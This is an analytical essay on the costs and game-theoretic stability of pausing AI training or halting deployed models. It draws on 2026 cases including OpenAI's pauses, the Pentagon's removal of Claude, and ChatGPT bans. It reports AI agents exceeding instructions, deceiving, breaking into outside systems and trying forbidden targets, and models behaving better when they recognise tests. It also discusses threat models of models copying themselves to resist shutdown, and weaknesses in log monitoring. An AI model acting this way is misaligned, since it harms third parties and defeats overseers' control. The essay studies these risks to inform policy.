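OpenAI began a second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It expected to have to pause again.

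Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had asked. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and making it persistent enough to finish. A more cautious model may therefore be less useful, and a less careful rival could win customers by offering a more useful one.

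When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost nothing they already had. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) published safety information about dots, its new always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

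The decision still had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It is unclear how many did. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept much of what it had paid for. It gave up sales of a better product until one of those versions was ready, but it would lose its competitive position only if users or developers left for good.

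On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now" and gave it a restricted release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The public could still use Google's other models. Any lost sales would depend on how long the restriction lasted and what competitors offered. There is no sign that OpenAI and Google coordinated, but when two companies withhold their best models in the same week, each loses less to the other than it would by acting alone.

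Withholding a finished model is also easier than not developing one. Both companies already had the new capabilities and could keep studying them or using them internally, so their decisions don't show whether a company would give up the rewards of being first.

### Why the pauses were affordable

These cases refute the claim that no company can slow down at all unless its rivals do, but they are much weaker evidence about a long pause. In the RAND model, the chance of winning depends only on each country's pace in the round when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, a country that slows to the baseline pace for one round while its rival is also at that pace gives up an expected gain of only 1.6 from accelerating. The model's assumptions almost guarantee that a short pause loses a country little. Real leads probably accumulate, so a year-long delay could do more damage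 than 26 separate two-week delays, each followed by a chance to catch up.

A short pause still poses the dilemma, however. With c = 10, slowing down for that one round avoids an expected harm of only 1, which is less than the 1.6. A short pause removes little danger if the company only waits, but OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments and expand its monitoring, and those improvements remained after training resumed.

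OpenAI also had reasons to stop that did not depend on its rivals' choices. Its agents had attacked other businesses, and its safety policy committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level of risk. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The government had already delayed the full release of an earlier model. Abraham and colleagues mention that rapid development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that reduces the advantage of being first, and something like this may have happened to OpenAI. If so, the company was in a harmony game for as long as the repairs took.

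Managers can estimate the cost of a pause for repairs because it ends when the engineers finish, but a pause to wait for a solution to an unsolved safety problem has no predictable end. The longest delays in these cases, including the one Anthropic announced in November, are measured in weeks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors who accept a delay of six weeks might not accept one of two years. A better test would be for a company to miss a whole generation of models while its rivals released theirs, and nothing in the 2026 record comes close to that.

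The same record offers little evidence that companies find it easier to halt a deployed system than to pause development. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which no customer used, but announced no such step for Sol. In later tests without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 percent of the time. OpenAI had a reason to treat the two models differently, because it believed the safeguards in its products would have prevented the break-in.

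OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations may not reflect ordinary use, and GPT-6.1 Astra appeared to be even more deceptive. But each time, OpenAI held back the model that customers did not yet have and kept the one they were using available. Anthropic did withdraw two models that customers were using, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026, but it did so to comply with export controls.

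## What it has cost to withdraw AI systems already in use

The loss from switching off an AI system depends on how much each user loses, how many users there are and how long they wait for a replacement. Few organisations have had to find out how large that loss is. The best-documented case began in March 2026, when the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months.

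Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over terms of use. Anthropic let the military use Claude for most purposes but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused to let a supplier restrict "a critical capability". The case is good evidence about the loss from switching off an AI system, but it reveals little about the safety gain because the Pentagon was not trying to prevent a catastrophe that would also have struck its rivals.

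### What the military used Claude for

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in March 2025 through partner companies such as the software firm Palantir.

The US military used Claude mainly to sift intelligence reports, look for patterns and summarise the findings faster than a human analyst could, according to a source cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The United States was then at war with Iran, and Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. He was speaking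 of AI in general, so Claude's share of that work is unclear.

Claude did not control weapons, and in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes it as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent. In a report that Air Force Times carried in March, Pentagon employees and contractors said some staff had gone further and built agents to search large amounts of data, and many wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code.

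### Why the Pentagon had no substitute ready

Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Any replacement needed security approval. Anthropic's clearance to support classified projects had taken 18 months of vetting, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Rival AI companies had also made less effort to win the military's business through steps such as sending engineers to work alongside its staff.

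In January, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, realised how much the department depended on Claude. US forces had just captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael began to worry that the software might fail or refuse a request during the next raid. So the Pentagon decided to withdraw Claude partly because it feared that someone else might withdraw it first. Organisations that depend heavily on one system have good reason to leave it while they can still choose the timing.

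Anthropic could not have switched Claude off. The District Court found it undisputed that once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see what users ask it. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a model on a classified network, it would therefore have to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it.

A senior official told Axios in February that any break with Anthropic would need an "orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat makes sense only if the Pentagon expected to be worse off without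 Claude.

### Six months that became seven

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Several civilian agencies stopped within days. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for government staff, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department was already disabling Claude on 2 March when it told its employees to work out what depended on it and what could replace it. A court suspended Trump's order on 26 March, so agencies that wanted Claude back could restore it after about four weeks.

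These timetables are a rough guide to dependence. Civilian agencies could stop before they had substitutes, but the Pentagon could not. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also allowed for exemptions beyond the deadline in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

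In the meantime, the military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran. It would hardly have done so if its commanders had expected Claude to fail. They acted as though several more months of using Claude were worth the risk that their own department had called unacceptable.

Estimates of how long replacement would take varied because people were describing different steps. A source close to Palantir said swapping one model for another was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in mid-March that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). One contractor thought recertifying systems built on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18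 months.

The Pentagon moved faster than Saunders expected but missed its first target. The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May, seven weeks after the memo that set the final date. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

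So the Pentagon replaced most of a deeply embedded system in about 28 weeks. It had made the change a priority, and several rival companies wanted the work. An ordinary department replacing an ordinary system might well take as long as Saunders thought.

Maven, which Palantir had partly built around Claude, moved off the model months before the other systems did. One company ran Maven and knew where it used Claude, while people elsewhere first had to find the model. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought relies on Claude. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of Claude by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. When a model is used in many places, finding every use may take longer than replacing it.

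### Resistance from users

Many users did not want to stop. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers could lose agents they had built. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in programs like Excel.

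Few people defied the order openly. One official said that "no one wants to end their career over this". But some staff delayed because they were still building workflows with Claude, and others because they expected the dispute to end. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. That hope was reasonable, since on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

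A safety halt could have the same problem. Users who expect a short halt have little reason to retrain staff or rebuild software, so they will have no substitute if it lasts. Telling people that a halt is temporary may therefore make them more willing to accept it at first, but increase the harm if it continues.

Even a good replacement brings new errors. Experienced users knew which of Claude's answers to check, and Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She thought the people who had built the most elaborate workflows were most at risk.

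Officials disagree about how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo justifying its removal, so he had a reason to praise the new models. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it could replace four hours of work on government systems. That official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so this remark isn't a fair comparison of the models either.

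### Who paid and who gained

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. It first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from its staff and the public. xAI also gained access. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements on 1 May with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

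Anthropic lost, or feared losing, the most money. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but it told the District Court that it would lose far more if the government's measures stood in full: at least half, and possibly all, of its revenue related to the department, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

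Most of that feared loss would have come from the punishment attached to the withdrawal. Hegseth had at first told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. A government that only switched off a dangerous system would have no reason to do this, so Anthropic's feared loss of billions is much too high an estimate of what a halt would cost.

Much of the money also moved from one American company to another, so the loss to the United States was smaller than the loss to Anthropic. The country's loss consisted of poorer service while replacements were prepared, the work of rebuilding and approving systems, and any lasting difference in quality. Contractors bore some of this. Their trade associations told the District Court of terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray".

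The military remained at least as dependent on AI after the withdrawal. It now has several suppliers instead of one, so the failure of any one would be less serious, but its staff are also using AI more. One official told Vincent that nobody on the team may bring work into the office without having run it through AI at least once.

### What the courts weighed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled in opposite ways on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. But she held that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so her ruling did not oblige anyone to resume using Claude.

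A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch but reasoned that it could still shape each new version through training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate subversion and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its terms. Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

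Earlier in the case, the appeals court had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of vital AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The comparison hardly included the analysts and developers who lost Claude, because their own department had ordered the removal. If an outside regulator had ordered it on safety grounds, the Pentagon would probably have described in court everything it stood to lose.

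### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers went through a much milder halt that summer. On 12 June 2026 the company switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after releasing them. A US government directive had barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. The suspension lasted several weeks.

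A few days is too short for an organisation to rebuild its software around a model or forget how to work without it. Customers still had the older Claude models they had been using the week before, so they lost roughly the difference in usefulness between the old models and the new ones. That could matter a good deal to someone who had bought access for a task only the new models could do, but most users could carry on almost as before.

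Anthropic objected that its rivals' models had the same flaw that had led to the directive. If so, Anthropic, like a party that halts alone, was at a competitive disadvantage while its rivals kept similar models online.

The contrast with the Pentagon suggests that it helps to know how long a system has been in use before estimating L. Claude had been on classified networks for more than a year when the removal began, long enough for staff to build agents, workflows and habits around it.

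### Programmers and investors without ChatGPT

Pentagon staff described their losses in interviews. Economists have tried to measure what people lose without AI by studying times when ChatGPT suddenly became unavailable.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. If output in Italy and the other countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change in Italy was due to the ban.

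Programmers' output in Italy fell by around 50 percent over the first two working days after ChatGPT was blocked, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so at least some programmers probably recovered by getting ChatGPT back rather than by learning to work without it. If OpenAI had switched off its servers, those tools would not have restored access, and the recovery might have been slower.

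A drop of 50 percent is hard to believe, however, even if some programmers spent those two days setting up ways round the ban. ChatGPT was only four months old, and average output could halve only if the programmers who relied on it had been producing at least half of all the code. If they had been producing exactly half, they would have had to stop work completely.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports more mixed results. It measures the quality as well as the quantity of code produced by more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. These results do not show a general collapse in output. The less experienced group may have been using ChatGPT badly or wasting time on it.

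Both papers describe programmers who pasted questions into a chatbot. Schieferdecker describes programmers whose agents now write and revise whole projects, and they would lose more if those agents were withdrawn. The Italian results therefore show what happened at the time but can't be used to estimate the effects of a withdrawal in 2026.

Service outages are another way to test the effects of withdrawing an AI system, because they come without warning and aren't politically motivated. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao examined stock trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell, especially for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, which suggests that investors had been using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

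But outages usually last hours. An investor who can't use ChatGPT at noon may trade that evening instead. Short outages also give people no time to find a substitute, so multiplying one afternoon's loss by 365 would misstate the loss from a year's halt. The result could be too high, because people adapt, or too low, because they use up their savings and can't postpone work any longer.

### One model or all of them

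| Case | Who lost | How much | For how long | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's removal of Claude | Military staff and contractors | Agents and workflows to rebuild, some tasks done by hand | About seven months from order to final deadline | OpenAI, xAI and other newly approved suppliers |
| The same removal | Anthropic | A contract worth up to $200 million, and feared losses of billions elsewhere | Designation upheld in September 2026 | The same suppliers |
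| Trump's order to civilian agencies | Agency staff | Access to Claude | About four weeks, or longer where agencies stayed off it | A rival model, in at least one contract |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's customers | The newest models, with older ones still running | Several weeks | Rivals, if customers switched |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Programmers | Around half of output in the first estimate, mixed effects in the second | Two working days in the first estimate | Probably providers of tools for getting round the block |
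| ChatGPT outages | Investors | Some trading, perhaps only postponed | Hours | Nobody obvious |

In all of these cases, comparable AI was still running somewhere. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, Anthropic's customers could use older models, and Italians could connect through another country. The cases therefore don't show what people would lose if every comparable model stopped at once. A halt would mean stopping them all if the danger came from a whole generation of models rather than one product.

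That loss could be much larger than the sum of the individual losses. When one hospital stops using AI to read scans, it can hire a few more radiologists or send the scans elsewhere. If every hospital stops in the same week, they all need the same radiologists, and the firms that might have taken the extra work are short of staff too. Any loss of skill would make the shortage worse.

A simple calculation shows how much substitutes and notice matter. Suppose an AI service is worth 1 unit a month more than doing the same work without AI, and a halt lasts 12 months. Users need six months to switch to another model, which then provides 90 percent of that value. The calculation excludes the one-off expense of rebuilding software.

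| What stops | Calculation | L |
|---|---|---|
| One model, with six months' notice | 12 × 0.1 | 1.2 |
| One model, without notice | 6 × 1 + 6 × 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All comparable models | 12 × 1 | 12 |

If these are the same units as in the earlier worked example, and the danger and the competitive penalty are unchanged, the same service with the same users would put two parties in a different game at each of the three losses. They would be in a harmony game with an L of 1.2, an assurance game with 6.6 and a prisoner's dilemma with 12.

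The Pentagon's experience is closest to the first row, although its replacements took longer than six months and some staff lost time. The Pentagon changed suppliers, so its experience doesn't show that a military could give up AI altogether with no more disruption.

Giving notice also carries a risk of harm, because the system keeps running while users prepare. In the worked example, two running systems cause each party an expected harm of 15 a year, or 7.5 over six months. Six months' notice would reduce L by only 5.4, so two parties that believed those figures would do better to stop at once. Waiting would make sense only if the expected harm were below 10.8 a year. The Pentagon could withdraw Claude slowly because it was willing, in practice, to keep using it in a war.

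## How certain and how widely shared the safety gain from halting is

People who lose an AI system can usually say what they miss, but they find it much harder to say how much safer they are. The safety gain depends on whether the system was dangerous, whether switching it off removed the danger, and whether a rival's system poses the same danger anyway.

### Multiplying the doubts

In the worked model, the yearly risk of catastrophe was 10 percent with one system running and 15 percent with two. Suppose officials reached those figures by assuming a 50 percent chance that such systems are dangerous at all. If they are dangerous, the risk is 20 percent with one running and 30 percent with two.

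The officials may also doubt that a halt would work. Suppose they see a 0.5 probability that the systems are dangerous and think a joint halt would remove 60 percent of the danger. With H at 100, the halt then removes an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9. It would remove 30 if they were certain both that the systems were dangerous and that halting would end the danger.

The table below keeps L at 5 and V at 3 and changes only these two beliefs.

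| Chance that the systems are dangerous | Share of the danger a halt removes | Product | Harm a joint halt removes | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 30 | Harmony |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 15 | Assurance |
| 50% | 60% | 0.3 | 9 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 3.6 | Deadlock |

Users depend on the systems equally in every row. Doubt alone can therefore take two governments through the same games as growing dependence does.

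The two beliefs are connected, because a more dangerous system may also be harder to shut down. The second column must give the share a halt would remove if the system were dangerous. A successful shutdown drill on a well-behaved system is weak evidence of that share.

A rival's system affects the calculation separately, through the difference between p1 and p2. Suppose both governments run the same flawed model and one copy is enough to cause the whole disaster, so the risk from a dangerous model is 30 percent whether one copy runs or two. With the beliefs in the second row, a government that halts alone gains no safety, but one that restarts alone after a joint halt restores an expected harm of 15, compared with 10 in the earlier case. The joint halt is therefore more stable, and each government needs to be only 53 percent sure that the other will halt, down from 60 percent. Anthropic's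 objection that rivals' models shared Fable 5's flaw was a good argument against making Anthropic halt alone, but it also supports a halt that covers everyone.

Leading developers seem to face similar dangers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This makes it hard to believe that only one of the companies has a problem, though it does not show that their systems are equally dangerous.

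### What a halt leaves running

A developer that switches off its public service can still use the model internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use of its models than through customers' use. If so, halting only customer access causes most of the loss but removes little of this danger. OpenAI's halt in July was closer to the opposite, since it stopped many of the agents in the company's own research clusters. Halting customer access would do more to reduce the danger of misuse, because someone seeking help with a biological weapon is more likely to be a customer than an employee.

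The model also continues to exist after a halt. An order to delete it has to cover every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, the snapshots developers save during training. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs of the training run would not prove to a rival that every copy was gone, since someone might extract the weights indirectly by measuring the hardware as it works. A developer that wanted to keep a secret copy could do this far more easily than an outside thief, because it already has the machines.

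A halt can end whenever somebody restarts the model. If the fear was mistaken, users can get their service back. But if the model is dangerous and nobody repairs it during the halt, a year's halt only postpones the danger. A rival must also consider that a copy may still be running in secret, and a promise to delete the weights does little to rule that out.

Barnett also considers future models that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Researchers at RAND have examined extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. For such a model, q could be close to zero no matter how much a government was willing to sacrifice.

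### What inspectors would have to check

A pause on training and a halt of inference require different inspections. The comparison below draws on Barnett's plan for international restraint.

| | Pause on training | Halt of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites matter | Data centres large enough for a frontier training run, which takes 10,000 GPUs or more | Any cluster able to run the model, which may need only a few GPUs |
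| What inspectors look for | Training above the agreed amount of computing | The banned model, or forbidden work such as weapons design |
| What happens to existing weights | Developers may keep and use them | Inspectors watch for copies leaving the developer, and may have arrived too late |
| Who else needs watching | Researchers who might find ways to train dangerous models with less computing | Anyone who may already hold a copy |
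| What happens to other AI services | They continue | They continue only if inspectors can distinguish approved models from banned ones |

Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records can help reveal a large data centre without anyone entering it, but they are much less likely to reveal a handful of chips in an office. Customers can confirm that a commercial service has gone offline, but they cannot tell whether the developer is still running the model internally.

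A pause gets harder to inspect over time because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 GPUs to train today, an equally capable one would take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate and only 28 at the faster one. At the faster rate, inspectors would then have to search for clusters almost as small as those that matter in a halt. Barnett therefore thinks that any pause longer than a few months also needs some restrictions on research. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, since few people can now advance the frontier, but this would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

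The START treaties are a precedent for intrusive inspection, because under them the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a missile is much harder to hide than a file, and governments may refuse to open military data centres to a rival.

A pause is easier to verify than a halt. If two governments agree on how dangerous their systems are, easier verification raises the safety gain they can expect from a pause relative to a halt.

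### What a running system reveals

Evidence of danger supports switching off a system in use more directly than it supports pausing development, because a system in use leaves logs and sometimes causes incidents. No such records exist for a model that hasn't been built, so the case for a pause has to rely on forecasts.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 11 and 35 percent. The conditions were unusual because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards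 that Anthropic puts on generally released models. Still, the test measured how often a specific behaviour occurred, and other researchers can debate what the result means.

Logs are useful only if somebody searches the right ones. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff found records the scan had missed, among them a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

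This is far more evidence than anyone could have about an untrained model, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident. Claude was also reviewing records of Claude, so it may have overlooked behaviour that a different reviewer would have found suspicious. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, and had mistakenly connected the models to the internet after telling them they were in a simulation. So the incidents are partly evidence of careless testing.

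A fault in the safeguards can also go unnoticed for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping build biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

Forecasts leave much more room for disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades with experts' estimate of a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is the narrower event, so the two views are even further apart than the two percentages. With L and V both at 3, as used earlier for a pause, and H at 100, a joint pause is stable if one developer carrying on alone would create a risk above 6 percent. A government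 would therefore keep to the pause if it took Amodei's estimate as that risk, but not if it took the experts' estimate.

Developers can learn something about a future model from smaller or earlier ones, but Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This weakens the evidence about systems already running, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

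Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, doubts that anyone can yet turn such evidence into a reliable estimate. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to pass. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster. This uncertainty affects a pause more than a halt, since it concerns models that developers have not built yet.

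### How far METR could confirm that the risk was low

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give the best indication of how well outsiders can judge a running system. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. In METR's review of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and were not sure that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

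The review was a fairly light one, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR had much more access when it examined a different danger, that AI might take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

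Greater access did not remove the uncertainty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. A rival company or government can read METR's conclusion but cannot check most of the evidence behind it. Logs can therefore inform one party about its own system while doing little to bring two parties' estimates closer together, as a joint halt requires.

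METR's reasons for agreeing also matter for the choice between halting and pausing. If Anthropic's July models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, switching them off would have removed little danger. More capable successors would lack that protection, so pausing could bring a much larger safety gain than halting, though it would be harder to estimate. The worked model counts only expected harm, so a large but uncertain danger can justify more restraint than a small one that everybody understands.

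### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Uncertainty about how far people can go before disaster strikes can also change the game itself. The economist Scott Barrett modelled this in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) for countries deciding how much to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. In his model, each extra unit of cuts costs a country more than the last and brings every country a small benefit from slower warming. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a catastrophic loss, X.

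In Barrett's example, 20 countries must cut 600 units between them, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. A country that ignored the catastrophe and followed only its own interest would cut 1 unit. If the other 19 do their share, the last country saves 420.5 on balance by cutting 1 unit instead of 30, but it also brings the catastrophe on everyone, including itself. It will therefore do its share if X, its loss from the catastrophe, is greater than 420.5. In that case the countries are in an assurance game, because no country would make deep cuts if the others did nothing, and a treaty needs only to set each country's cut. If X is between 50 and 420.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would be better off avoiding the catastrophe together but each would gain by cheating.

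Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 450 to 750, with every value equally likely. The countries can rule out catastrophe only by cutting 37.5 units each. If one country cuts slightly less, it saves 36.5 per unit, while the probability of catastrophe rises by 1/300 per unit. It will therefore cut its full share only if X is at least 36.5 × 300, or 10,950. Acting together, the 20 countries would want to remove the risk entirely once X passed about 263. Between those two values they are in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the catastrophe may be far worse than one that would have led them all to cut their full share if they had known the threshold.

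These figures for an uncertain threshold follow from the payoff function in Barrett's article but differ from the figures given there. The article gives 13,323 for a range of 450 to 750. For a range of 590 to 610, it gives 8,703, but the payoff function implies about 590. Slight uncertainty about the threshold is therefore much less harmful than the article's figures suggest, though wide uncertainty is almost as harmful as they suggest.

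Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because risk-neutral countries respond to the average value of X, just as the governments in the worked model respond to the average value of H.

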